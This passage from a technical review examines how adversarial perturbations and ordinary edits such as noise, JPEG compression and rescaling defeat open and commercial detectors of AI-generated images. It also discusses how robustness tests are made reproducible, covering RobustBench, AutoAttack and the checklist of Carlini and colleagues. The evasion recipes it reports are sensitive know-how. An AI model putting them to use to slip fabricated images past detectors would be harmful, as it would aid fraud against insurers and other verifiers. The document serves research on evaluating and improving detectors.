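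Even within one family of networks, a small change in the network used to generate the perturbations could alter the results. Two of the CNNs differed only in whether the first layer reduces the image's resolution. Perturbations from the CNN without this reduction worked well on two other networks without it, including one with a quite different architecture, but not on the otherwise identical CNN that has it.

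*RAID* used seven detectors to repeat the comparison between families. The table gives the AUC of two of them, Wang and colleagues' CNN and Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector, at ε = 16/255 when only the source of the perturbation changes. The first row is calculated from the relative drops that *RAID* reports.

| Source of the perturbation | Wang's CNN | Ojha's CLIP-based detector |
|---|---|---|
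| None | about 0.98 | about 0.91 |
| The detector under test | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Another CNN, by Corvi and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Another CLIP-based detector, by Chen and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| All six other detectors together | 0.26 | 0.12 |

A tester who used only perturbations made against Chen's detector would have thought that Wang's CNN was almost immune. Averaging the loss over six detectors gives a weaker attack than using the best single detector, but it works on both targets, and the attacker does not need to know which family the target belongs to.

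The two studies disagree about whether perturbations transfer between networks that differ in the first layer. Corvi's detector is a version of Wang's without the early reduction in resolution, and in *RAID*, perturbations made against it destroyed the ranking of Wang's detector. De Rosa and colleagues found that such perturbations did not transfer. The studies used different training images and different versions of PGD, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A rule about which architectures share weaknesses therefore needs evidence from more than one set of trained networks.

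### Changing the attack but not its source

*RAID* also kept the source detectors fixed and changed the attack. It compared PGD, APGD and the Common Weakness Attack (CWA), which was designed to fool unseen models. All three attacks used ten steps and the same step size. The table gives the average relative drop in AUC on a detector outside the attacked group. *RAID* calls this the attack success rate, although it is not a share of images.

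| ε | PGD | APGD | CWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70.6% | 72.0% | 85.7% |
| 16/255 | 81.7% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| 32/255 | 88.7% | 89.9% | 89.5% |

Results for individual detectors varied much more between attacks than the averages did. At ε = 8/255, Wang's detector kept an AUC of 0.45 under PGD but only about 0.06 under CWA. At ε = 32/255, PGD was the stronger attack on Ojha's detector, reducing its AUC by 88.9%, compared with 70.9% for CWA. No single attack gives the lowest result for every detector and perturbation budget, so *RAID* published a total of 216,000 images from all three attacks.

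Step size also affected the results at ε = 8/255, where PGD lowered the AUC by 64.8% with steps of 0.01 and by 40.1% with steps of 0.05. A step of 0.05 is about 13 brightness levels, more than the budget of 8. Tripling the number of steps changed the results for the chosen step sizes by at most 4.6 points. *RAID* kept the attack short because a long search can fit the source detectors so closely that its perturbations work less well on other detectors.

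Detectors that weren't used to make the images varied widely in how well they withstood them. At ε = 16/255, the AUC of two recent detectors fell sharply, from 0.78 to 0.15 for OmniAID and from 0.93 to 0.34 for DDA. The AUC of a simpler detector built on DINOv2 fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. That detector may be more robust, or it may just have little in common with the seven detectors used to make the images. *RAID* therefore treats a good result on its images as inconclusive, though it counts a failure as evidence of weakness.

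Saving the altered images as PNG files changed the AUC by no more than 0.01, so rounding to whole pixel values had little effect at these budgets. At ε = 16/255, JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the relative drop for the CLIP-based detectors from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2%, but changed it by less than 5 percentage points for the other four.

This is the reverse of what the frequency explanation suggests, since JPEG should damage the fine-grained perturbations that work on CNNs more than the coarser ones. However, *RAID* measured each drop from the AUC on unaltered, uncompressed images, so the figures combine the effect of the attack with any harm that compression alone does to the detector. If compression weakened both the perturbations and the evidence the CNNs use to detect AI images, the two effects could cancel out. Testing unattacked images after compression would separate them.

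*RAID* also sent 50 real images and 50 pairs of original and altered AI-generated images to two commercial services. At a threshold of 0.5, both classified every real image as real.

| Service | Original AI images detected | Altered AI images detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 66% | 0% |
| HIVE | 60% | 44% |

The result for Sightengine is far outside the sampling error, and the attackers had no access to the service's internals. The evidence that the attack worked on HIVE is weaker because *RAID* gives only the totals. HIVE detected eight fewer of the 50 images after the attack. The p-value is about 0.008 if only those eight labels changed, but about 0.11 if the two rates came from separate samples. Both services also missed at least a third of the unaltered AI-generated images.

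### Attacks on reconstruction error

A training-free detector has no classifier whose loss an attacker can raise, but an attacker can use the gradients of its autoencoder. Demchenko and colleagues did this in August 2026 against three detectors that rely on reconstruction error. The attack makes an AI-generated image harder to reconstruct, so that its reconstruction error, the only property these detectors measure, resembles that of a real photograph.

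They compared three losses with the same PGD settings:

- the distance between the autoencoder's internal codes for the original and the altered image
- the LPIPS distance between the altered image and its reconstruction, which is also what the detectors measure
- the mean squared pixel difference between the altered image and its reconstruction

With the first two losses, the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below at ε = 3/255 or 4/255, about half the usual budget or less. The LPIPS loss was clearly the strongest. The squared-error loss was much weaker, and it failed against two detectors, HFI and RDD, when they used only the Stable Diffusion 2 autoencoder. A tester who tried only that loss might have called both detectors robust.

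A larger perturbation budget did not always strengthen the attack. When HFI used that autoencoder, the attack on the internal codes lowered its AUC to about 0.4 at ε = 4/255, but the AUC rose slightly at larger ε. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy from that of the image. A stronger perturbation may raise both errors, so that their difference stops growing. The rise could also be due to chance, since an AUC from 100 images of each kind has a sampling error of about 0.08.

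Changing the source model had less effect here than with trained classifiers. Perturbations computed with one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another, though they worked best when the autoencoders matched. The same altered images lowered the AUC of all three detectors, as expected, since all three measure nearly the same thing.

One part of RDD, which checks how well Stable Diffusion's denoising network can restore an image's internal code, became more useful under attack. It could barely separate the original Midjourney images from real ones, but perturbed images were harder to restore, so they became easier to detect as the perturbation budget grew. This helped the full detector against the attack on the internal codes, but much less against the attack using the LPIPS loss. The test used only 100 AI-generated images.

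JPEG compression at quality 90 after the attack raised the AUC slightly, because it damaged the perturbations. Stronger compression removed the benefit, since it also made unattacked images harder to classify.

### Detectors that withstand compression

Not all detectors are sensitive to compression. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested three detectors on photographs that AI tools had partly replaced (inpainting). They built the detectors on CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 and trained them on wholly AI-generated images. On one set of edited images, they compared uncompressed files with JPEGs at qualities 80 and 60, and they report robust performance at all three levels.

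Training probably explains much of this, because each image went through several rounds of JPEG compression and the detectors could learn to rely on traces that survive it. The CLIP-based detector may also have had little performance to lose, since its AUC on another inpainting collection was only 0.64. That explanation fits DINOv3 less well, which reached 0.86 on the same collection.

The compression test covered only pictures that the editing tool had regenerated in full, even when the user asked for a local change. Such pictures may carry traces of regeneration throughout, so the result may not hold for a small edit to an otherwise untouched photograph.

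Training on compressed images does not protect a detector against computed perturbations. De Rosa and colleagues trained all eight of their detectors on compressed and blurred images, but PGD with full access to the detector still succeeded on 100% of the images against each one.

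## Tests of commercial image detectors

Testers of a commercial detector can upload an image and get back a score, but they can't compute gradients because the vendor keeps the model secret. They have to use perturbations made for open detectors or try ordinary edits. In February 2026, Succinct Labs tried ordinary edits on seven services with AdversIm, a benchmark of 15,630 images.

### The images and the services

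AdversIm starts from 1,563 real photographs in eight classes, most of them chosen with fraud in mind. Five image models edited 825 of the photographs to show a dented car, a damaged product, a delivery bag in front of a door or a receipt with every price doubled. xAI's Grok described each of the other 738 (construction sites, restaurant food, news pictures and *Time* magazine's top 100 photographs of 2025), and the same five models generated new pictures from the descriptions.

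The models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, Seedream 4.5, Qwen-Image-2512 and a pre-release version of xAI's Grok Imagine. Together they produced 7,815 images. The table shows how many each service detected at a threshold of 0.5, before any further editing.

| Service | All AI images | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthScan | 95.3% | 88.4% (deliveries) | 99.8% (receipts) |
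| AI or Not | 93.8% | 73.6% (receipts) | 100.0% (food, news) |
| Resemble | 81.4% | 68.9% (products) | 92.9% (deliveries) |
| SightEngine | 48.9% | 16.1% (receipts) | 79.5% (*Time*) |
| Illuminarty | 40.7% | 20.5% (receipts) | 79.1% (food) |
| RealityDefender | 38.3% | 3.9% (receipts) | 80.5% (*Time*) |
| Winston AI | 36.2% | 0.3% (receipts) | 85.9% (food) |

Four of the services missed more than half of the AI images even when no attack was used. Most services rarely mislabelled real photographs, but Winston AI flagged 37% of the real delivery pictures as AI-generated.

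Some of the low detection rates come from the threshold. Illuminarty detected similar shares of the AI-generated images of construction sites (23.5%) and deliveries (20.6%), but its AUC was 0.907 for construction sites and 0.621 for deliveries. It ranked the construction images well, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the AI-generated ones. It could barely tell real delivery images from AI-generated ones.

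### Two recipes of ordinary edits

To save money, Succinct Labs edited images from only two of the five generators, the ones whose images the services had detected least often: Gemini (53.5% on average) and Grok (54.7%). The services had detected 78.0% of Qwen's images. Succinct Labs edited each Gemini and Grok image with both a mild and a strong recipe, which gave 1,563 × 2 × 2 = 6,252 edited images.

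Both recipes combine seven operations. Rotation, blur, film grain and cropping use the same default settings in both, and only the settings for random noise, JPEG compression and rescaling differ.

| Setting | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise intensity | 7 | 10 |
| JPEG quality | 70 | 50 |
| Scaling factor | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Succinct Labs illustrates the procedure with a photograph of a front door. The seven services gave the real photograph an average score of 0.21. The average rose to 0.69 after an AI model added a paper bag, then fell to 0.17 after the ordinary edits.

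In the best-known result, the detection rates of the three leading services fell from 98% to 36% for TruthScan, from 90% to 11% for Resemble and from 90% to 13% for AI or Not. Neither the paper nor *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a Succinct Labs blog post about the results, states which generator and recipe these figures describe.

The figures most likely describe Grok images, but they could be an average over Grok and Gemini images, and either recipe could have been used. They can't cover all five generators, because Succinct Labs edited images from only two, and the three starting rates differ from those in the table above. They probably don't describe Gemini images alone, because the paper calls TruthScan usable on those even after the strong recipe, and a rate of 36% hardly fits that description.

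If each figure covers all 1,563 images from one generator, its sampling error is at most 2.5 points, too small to explain drops of 62 to 79 points. However, the result covers at most two of the five generators, and images from those two evaded detection most often even before editing. The same recipes may therefore have less effect on images from the other three.

### How uneven the effect was

On Grok images, the mild recipe left most services with detection rates too low to be useful. Some exceptions remained under the strong recipe. TruthScan still detected receipts relatively well, and Illuminarty remained relatively effective on food.

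On Gemini images, TruthScan remained moderately effective in several classes after the mild recipe, and the strong recipe generally lowered its scores further. The three settings that differ between the recipes therefore mattered more in this case than for services that the mild recipe had already defeated on Grok images. This would be expected if a small extra change matters most while many scores are still near the threshold.

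RealityDefender's average score for AI images of damaged cars instead rose after both recipes, for both generators. The rise had little practical value, because RealityDefender had detected only 2% of the unedited car images in this part of the study. Its detection rate for cars across all five generators was 19.1%.

The exception matters more for the hypothesis that Succinct Labs had registered publicly in advance. The hypothesis was that for every class there is at least one generator and one recipe for which the average score falls on all seven services. In symbols, for a service d, a recipe p and AI images i from that class and generator, the average of

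d(p(i)) − d(i)

must be below zero for every d. The hypothesis covers all eight classes, so the car images refute it. Succinct Labs reports strong statistical support for it "with the exception noted above", which is fair as a description of the other seven classes.

Testing the hypothesis required 8 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 224 comparisons of scores before and after editing. Succinct Labs aimed for an overall false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. It divided the 5% by 4, because any of four combinations of generator and recipe could confirm the hypothesis for a class, and the 20% by 56, because the scores had to fall in every class and on every service. It calculated that 100 images per class are enough to detect an average change of about 0.55 standard deviations. Many of the measured changes for the three leading services exceeded 5 standard deviations.

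Registering a hypothesis in advance prevents a tester from choosing one after seeing the scores. But this hypothesis concerns only the direction of the average change, so a fall in score from 0.99 to 0.98 on every service would have confirmed it even if the services still detected every image. Advance registration therefore adds little to the evidence for the large drops in detection rate, which are a separate finding.

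### Lower scores or lost discrimination

Succinct Labs edited only AI images, so AdversIm cannot measure how the recipes affect false alarms. Its results therefore cannot establish whether a vendor could reverse the drop in detection by lowering the threshold. That may work if the edits also lower the scores of real photographs, but no threshold will help if the edits raise those scores to the level of the edited AI images.

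Succinct Labs also ran an analysis that does not depend on a threshold. It combined the seven services' scores by taking the highest, lowest or average for each image, and plotted how well each combination separated Grok images from real photographs. The highest and average scores worked well on unedited images. The edits weakened all three combinations, and after the mild recipe the lowest score did worse than chance.

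This is better evidence than the detection rates that the detectors became worse at telling AI images from real ones. But the benchmark contains no edited photographs, so it compares blurred and compressed AI images with unedited real ones. The editing therefore distinguishes the two groups, much as file format did in the image collection that Zhou and Wang examined. Editing the 1,563 real photographs with both recipes would have added 3,126 images, a fifth of the benchmark's size.

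The missing control matters in practice because an insurer's honest customers also crop their pictures and send them through apps that compress them. AdversIm would measure the right thing if only fraudsters sent edited images and everyone else sent untouched files.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) included this control in a small test in *AI-generated Image Detection*. Their benchmark, ImageDetectBench, mainly covers open detectors, but they also submitted 100 real photographs and 100 images from Stable Diffusion to Hive and Illuminarty. They then added random noise to all 200 and submitted them again.

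| Service | AI images detected | Real images correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 100% → 77% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 88% |
| Illuminarty | 80% → 14% | 80% → 100% | 80% → 57% |

Illuminarty's detection rate fell sharply, but its false alarms also fell from 20 to none, a change far larger than sampling error would explain. The noise evidently lowered the scores of real photographs too, so at least part of the lost detection came from a general drop in scores. Guo and colleagues report error rates at only one threshold, so their figures do not show how much detection a lower threshold would have restored.

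The noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 51 brightness levels, which is plainly visible. If the intensities in AdversIm are also in brightness levels, its noise was at most a fifth as strong. The two Illuminarty results therefore come from different edits, but Guo and colleagues' result shows why a test of an edit must include real photographs with that edit.

### Separating the edits

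Each AdversIm recipe applies seven operations together, so the results don't show which of them impaired detection. One might account for nearly all of the effect, or several might have an effect only in combination.

*AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark for research detectors, applies edits one at a time, including JPEG compression at quality 70 and 50 and shrinking to 0.7 or 0.5 of the original size. MAFDNet had the highest accuracy of the detectors under mild to moderate compression. But blur with a standard deviation of one pixel reduced its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and two pixels brought it close to chance. Combining the edits would have hidden the difference between its resistance to compression and its weakness to blur.

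For commercial services, the clearest evidence about a cause comes from a study of inpainted photographs, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026). Many inpainting tools pass the entire photograph through an autoencoder, which slightly alters the fine texture everywhere, even outside the area the user selected. Nebioglu and colleagues copied the original pixels back outside that area and left the redrawn part as it was.

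| Measure | Hive | Sightengine |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, standard inpainting | 83.4% | 86.2% |
| Detection rate, original background restored | 10.2% | 12.0% |
| AUC, standard inpainting | 0.921 | 0.935 |
| AUC, original background restored | 0.578 | 0.588 |

The researchers tested 1,000 images on each service and saved the real and altered versions through the same JPEG procedure, so the file format cannot explain the drop in AUC. A uniform shift in scores cannot explain it either, because that would leave AUC unchanged. The AI-generated content was identical before and after the background was restored, so both services had relied mostly on the altered background.

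A test of Corvi and colleagues' open detector supports this explanation. It flagged 91% of real photographs that had only passed through the autoencoder and contained no AI-generated content. It also flagged 89% of ordinary inpainted images and 11% of those with the original background restored.

Ordinary damage to the image had less effect. Nebioglu and colleagues separately applied blur, a bright spot of light and JPEG compression at quality 80. Hive's accuracy stayed at 88% or above in each case and Sightengine's at 69% or above, compared with about 55% for both after the background was restored. The JPEG setting was gentler than either of AdversIm's, so this result does not conflict with the failures there. It shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, since restoring the background lowered accuracy more even though it made the picture more faithful to the original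 photograph.

The redrawn area was usually small, with a median of about 4% of the picture, and a vendor could reasonably argue that a photograph with 96% original pixels is not an AI-generated image. But then the service should not have flagged the version with the same redrawn area and a reprocessed background.

Users can produce these hard-to-detect images unintentionally, because Photoshop's Generative Fill and settings in two open-source tools preserve the original background. Corvi and colleagues' detector was only 57% to 58% accurate on images straight from these tools. Nebioglu and colleagues ran this test only on open detectors, so the accuracy of Hive and Sightengine on these images is unknown.

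### From failed services to a fundamental limit

Succinct Labs concludes that AI-based detection is fundamentally limited and that people should instead use cryptographic records of origin to prove which images are real. The company is developing infrastructure for such proofs, so it benefits if customers lose confidence in detectors. Others can check its measurements more easily than its conclusion because it has published its images, code and detector data.

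The blog post also states that "Simple post-processing broke every one" of the seven detectors, but the paper describes TruthScan as usable on Gemini images after the strong recipe. Even if every service had failed, the result would only show how those models performed when Succinct Labs tested them. Vendors can train their detectors on edited images, as Guo and colleagues recommend for the open detectors in their benchmark.

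Guo and colleagues also prefer an alternative to detectors of this kind, in their case watermarks. A watermark is a hidden signal that the maker of an image generator adds to its images so that software can recognise the images later. Two watermark detectors made no errors, with or without noise, on the 200 images that Guo and colleagues sent to Hive and Illuminarty.

Perturbations computed by PGD with full access to the detectors still removed every watermark they were tested on, with changes of at most 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels. Watermarks also can't help detect images from generators that don't add them, as both Guo and colleagues and Succinct Labs acknowledge.

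### What a vendor's interface hides

A score from a commercial service depends on preprocessing that the tester cannot see. One service may shrink a photograph by averaging pixels, which weakens any noise the tester added, while another may crop it at full resolution, which preserves the noise. A tester who finds the first service more robust cannot tell whether its model or its resizing is responsible.

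File format may have a similar effect. On the DFBench (2025) leaderboard, Resemble's detector was 90.4% accurate on PNG files and 90.8% on TIFF, but 81.2% on JPEG and 82.2% on WEBP. JPEG and WEBP usually discard some image data during compression, while PNG and TIFF usually keep all of it. This loss could explain the gap of about nine points, but so could differences between the pictures in each format.

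A vendor can also replace its model without telling anyone. Succinct Labs tested the unedited images first and used those results to choose which generators' images to edit. An update between the two phases would have mixed the effect of the new model with the effect of the edits. Updates cannot plausibly explain the overall result, because several vendors would have had to make their detectors much worse at the same time, but an update could distort the figure for any one service.

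Later testers can use the published AdversIm scores to recalculate detection rates at another threshold, and they can send the same images to the same services again. If the new scores differ, the vendor may have improved its model in general or trained it on the public benchmark. Guo and colleagues suggest that similar training might explain Hive's perfect result on their unaltered images, which came from public sources and a public generator.

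Published detection rates for the same service vary widely. Sightengine detected 86% of Nebioglu and colleagues' inpainted images but 49% of the AI images in AdversIm. Illuminarty detected 80% of Guo and colleagues' images in 2024 and 41% of those in AdversIm. Newer generators and different kinds of images probably explain much of the variation, but the services' models may also have changed. Nobody can separate these causes without access to the old versions.

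Query limits restrict the attacks that a tester can try. Guo and colleagues had to upload images by hand, at most 100 a day, and Hive did not reply when they asked about paid programmatic access. In their tests of open detectors, they allowed one attack, Square Attack, up to 10,000 queries per image. At 100 a day, a single image could take 100 days, and the vendor might change the model in that time.

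The two commercial services were tested only with noise. Results for open detectors suggest that such tests can miss serious weaknesses. DE-FAKE, which examines an image together with a caption, was still 88% accurate after JPEG compression at quality 40. But under a PGD attack with full access to the detector, it missed every AI image at a budget of 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

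## What makes a robustness result reproducible

If a vendor changes its model, nobody can repeat an earlier test of it. With an open classifier, a second team can run the same code on the same weights and images and should get almost the same accuracy. That makes the result repeatable, but it is valid only if the measured accuracy is also close to the classifier's accuracy under the best attack within the budget.

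Weak attacks can give repeatable results that are wrong. Suppose a classifier labels all 10,000 test images correctly. Adversarial examples exist for 3,000 of them, but a single run of PGD has only a 0.0005 probability of finding one for each of these images. The attack succeeds on an average of 1.5 images per run, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Nearly every run gives a robust accuracy between 99.95% and 100%, although the true value is 70%.

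Agreement between runs depends heavily on the size of the test set. If chance acts separately on each of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of robust accuracy between runs can't exceed 0.5 points, however weak the attack is. Repeating a test with several random seeds (the numbers that determine the software's random choices) therefore shows how precise the result is, but not how far the measured accuracy is above the worst-case accuracy.

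### How stable a fixed protocol can be

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe their public ranking of robust classifiers and measure how much its results vary. They ran AutoAttack, the ranking's standard test, with four random seeds on each of four classifiers.

| Images and norm | Average robust accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds | Time per test on one GPU |
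|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 1.6 hours |

Each of the 10,000 test images counts for 0.01 percentage points, so the largest deviation is about two images. The sampling error for a test of that size is up to one point either way. All four classifiers come from work on adversarial training, where AutoAttack usually performs well, so the figures may not hold for classifiers with masked gradients.

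Software versions had a larger effect than seeds. Using different versions of PyTorch and its image library torchvision changed accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 images. Croce and colleagues suspect that small differences in preprocessing, such as resizing, are the cause, and they now require a specific version of each library. They expect no effect on the ranking but do not report how the versions change robust accuracy.

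### The rules of RobustBench

In their RobustBench ranking, Croce and colleagues fix the perturbation budget for each dataset, for example 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm. For ImageNet they also fix the 5,000 test images. Researchers who submit a classifier must publish a paper and share the trained weights, and Croce and colleagues then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a classifier without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified.

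They accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero, because gradient attacks can't work without them.
- The classifier involves no randomness. Otherwise its answer can change from one run to the next, and even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- The classifier does not solve an optimisation problem for each input, which would make gradients very expensive or difficult to compute.

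Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often only make gradient attacks harder. The limits make AutoAttack more reliable on the ranking, but its good record there doesn't show how reliable it is on the defences they exclude.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a classifier that meets all three conditions. The k-winners-take-all defence had a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the standard test, but only 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Outsiders can submit results from stronger attacks, and the ranking shows the lowest known robust accuracy in a separate column.

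As of July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models in four RobustBench rankings. Of these, 98 are for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm and date from 2018 to 2024. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, checked RobustBench's code at the end of August 2025 and recorded its last change as 31 March 2025. RobustBench is still a large collection for testing attacks, but it is less useful for judging the newest defences.

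### Standard tests and tailored attacks

Researchers disagree about how much weight a standard test such as AutoAttack deserves. Its main advantage is comparability, because every classifier faces the same attacks and a defence's inventor can't choose a weak one, even by accident. Attacks tailored to a particular defence also take time and expertise, so many defences are never tested with one. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit such attacks, and Croce and colleagues report that too few did.

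Carlini and colleagues consider a test without an adaptive attack, one tailored to the defence, "of very limited utility" because existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences. A new defence may stop those attacks for reasons that a real attacker could quickly work around. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that once a standard test becomes the target, researchers may also unintentionally adapt their defences to it.

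But the result of a tailored attack depends on how well the attack is implemented. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) corrected the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because a bug had made the perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. In the corrected version, which also included results from a second team, the defence's robust accuracy was 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, instead of the 4% and 1% first reported. The defence still failed, but the bug had exaggerated the failure by 7 and 13 percentage points.

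The choice of attacks can change which model ranks first on RobustBench. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal features of a trained classifier. Bunzel lists its largest CIFAR-10 model first, with a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. In the RobustBench README, Croce and colleagues give 73.10% for the same model and place it second, behind a classifier with 73.71%. The README probably gives the lowest known figure, as it does for at least two older entries, so a further attack seems to have lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy by about two percentage points and moved it out of first place.

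*MeanSparse* (2024) reports a test of its own defense against an adaptive attack that avoids changing the features the defense suppresses. On a smaller network, this attack was stronger than ordinary PGD with 50 steps, but most of the claimed gain in robustness remained.

The new ranking is not conclusive either, because the top classifier may have faced fewer tailored attacks. Testers therefore commonly report results from both standard and tailored attacks. The standard result is fairer for comparing classifiers, while the lower of the two better estimates a classifier's worst case.

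### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist from mistakes that had invalidated earlier tests. Most of the checks below compare two attacks when the tester can predict which one should be stronger.

| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Many small steps succeed more often than one large step | Faulty code or a bad step size |
| Success does not fall as the budget grows | The search misses adversarial examples within its reach |
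| An unlimited budget defeats the classifier | Faulty code or masked gradients |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The search stopped too early |
| Gradient attacks succeed where gradient-free attacks do | Masked gradients |
| Computed perturbations succeed more often than random noise | The search goes in useless directions |
| The attack succeeds once the tester removes the defence | Another component blocks the attack |

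An attack's success rate should not fall as the perturbation budget grows, because every image permitted at ε = 4 is also permitted at ε = 8. An attack that succeeds on fewer images at ε = 8 has missed adversarial examples that it found at ε = 4. A steady rise is weaker evidence about the attack's quality, because an attack may find only a fifth of the existing adversarial examples at every budget and still produce a smooth curve.

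With an unlimited budget, the attacker can change every pixel by the full brightness range and replace the whole picture, so robust accuracy should be zero. Even with a budget of half that range, the attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right on at most 10% of inputs.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, found that one iterative attack left a small network with a robust accuracy of 16% even when the attack could use the full brightness range. The study attributes this failure to gradient masking with the cross-entropy loss. At a normal budget, the same attack could have produced a plausible robust accuracy with no sign that it was wrong.

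The number of steps an attack needs varies too much for a general rule. At ε = 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect attacks with full access to the model to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1/255, while gradient-free attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Doubling the steps shows whether the search stopped too early, but not whether it got stuck. For example, it won't reveal that a PGD run has entered a loop, since the extra steps only repeat the old ones. Rerunning the attack from new starting points and with a different step size tests for this.

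Gradient-free attacks and random noise use less information than gradient attacks, so they should rarely succeed on an image where a gradient attack fails. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images. If even one succeeds on an image where the main attack failed, the main attack missed an adversarial example.

They call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". Some useless defences probably pass every check, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which has held up well, fails at least one. A failed check is therefore a reason to repair the attack, but passing them all is only moderate evidence that the attack is strong.

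### Accuracy at every budget

A plot of robust accuracy against ε lets readers make several of these checks at once. The curve should start at the accuracy on unaltered images, never rise, and reach zero once ε is large enough.

An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation gives robust accuracy at every perturbation limit ε in one run. If the smallest perturbations found for five images are 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 brightness levels, robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 4, 40% at ε = 8 and zero at ε = 14.

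### The worst result for each input

AutoAttack's rule, that an image counts as robust only if every attack on it fails, suits any set of attacks. With c(a, i) equal to 1 if the classifier is right on image i after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong, robust accuracy over n images is

(1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ c(a, i)

The formula takes the minimum over attacks for each image before summing over images. If two attacks each break a different half of the images, the formula gives a robust accuracy of zero, while the lower of the two attacks' averages is 50%. Averaging over attacks is worse, because adding a useless attack then raises the reported robustness. Croce and colleagues list this among the flaws of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image result in practice, but checking this for a given test requires the full calculation.

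### Comparing results on the same images

The same image-by-image record allows a more sensitive comparison of two attacks. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly, attack A breaks 400 of them and attack B breaks 420. If each attack had used its own sample of images, the two-point gap would be weak evidence that the attacks differ, with a p-value of about 0.36. Since both used the same images, the tester can look only at those that one attack broke and the other did not.

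| | Attacks mostly agree | Attacks often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by both | 395 | 200 |
| Broken only by A | 5 | 200 |
| Broken only by B | 25 | 220 |
| Robust accuracy against both | 57.5% | 38.0% |
| p-value for the difference | 0.0003 | 0.35 |

If the attacks were equally strong, each image on which they disagree would be as likely to fall to A as to B. In the first column, the question becomes how often 30 tosses of a fair coin would split 25 to 5 or more unevenly. The probability is

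2 · [ C(30,0) + C(30,1) + … + C(30,5) ] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0003

where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 30 images. This is the exact McNemar test. In the second column, the totals are the same but the evidence for a difference disappears. The two attacks also complement each other there, so running both lowers robust accuracy by 20 points more than running B alone.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports such counts for its own attack and a rival set of attacks. Few papers do, which makes small changes in ranking hard to judge. For instance, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench on the same 1,000 images. Under PGD with 100 steps, one classifier scored 48.4% and another 46.0%, but under AutoAttack the first scored 42.4% and the second 43.1%.

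After the reversal, the lead is only seven images. If the two classifiers disagreed on only those seven, the p-value would be 0.016. If they disagreed on 207 images, split 107 to 100, it would be about 0.68. The published totals fit either case, although it would be surprising for two different networks to disagree on only seven images.

### Lower bounds and what they cost

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget ε changes the model's answer, and such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a two-class linear model with weights w, whose score is a distance m from the threshold, no attack can shift the score by more than ε‖w‖₁, so the answer cannot change if m is larger than that.

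One simple method for deep networks computes the range of values each unit can take and passes those ranges through the layers, but the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, and the next unit computes their difference. The difference is always zero, but the method treats the two ranges separately and so allows anything from −1 to 1. As a result, it may fail to certify an image that no attack can break.

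Exact methods avoid the looseness of certified lower bounds but take too long for most networks. Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method keeps the running time manageable as the problem grows. They leave certificates out of their ranking because the lower bounds are often far too low, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

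Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that certified defences often had far lower estimated robustness than the best defences without proofs. A certificate also covers only the images the tester checked. On those images, it guarantees that no later attack can push robust accuracy below the certified figure, which testing with attacks cannot do.

### What other teams need to know

Readers need the number of test inputs to work out the sampling error. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report every attack setting, explain how they chose it, and release the code, the exact trained weights and a single command that classifies an input with the full defence. Missing code makes re-testing slower. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. That may be one reason why, by Carlini and colleagues' estimate,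 only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

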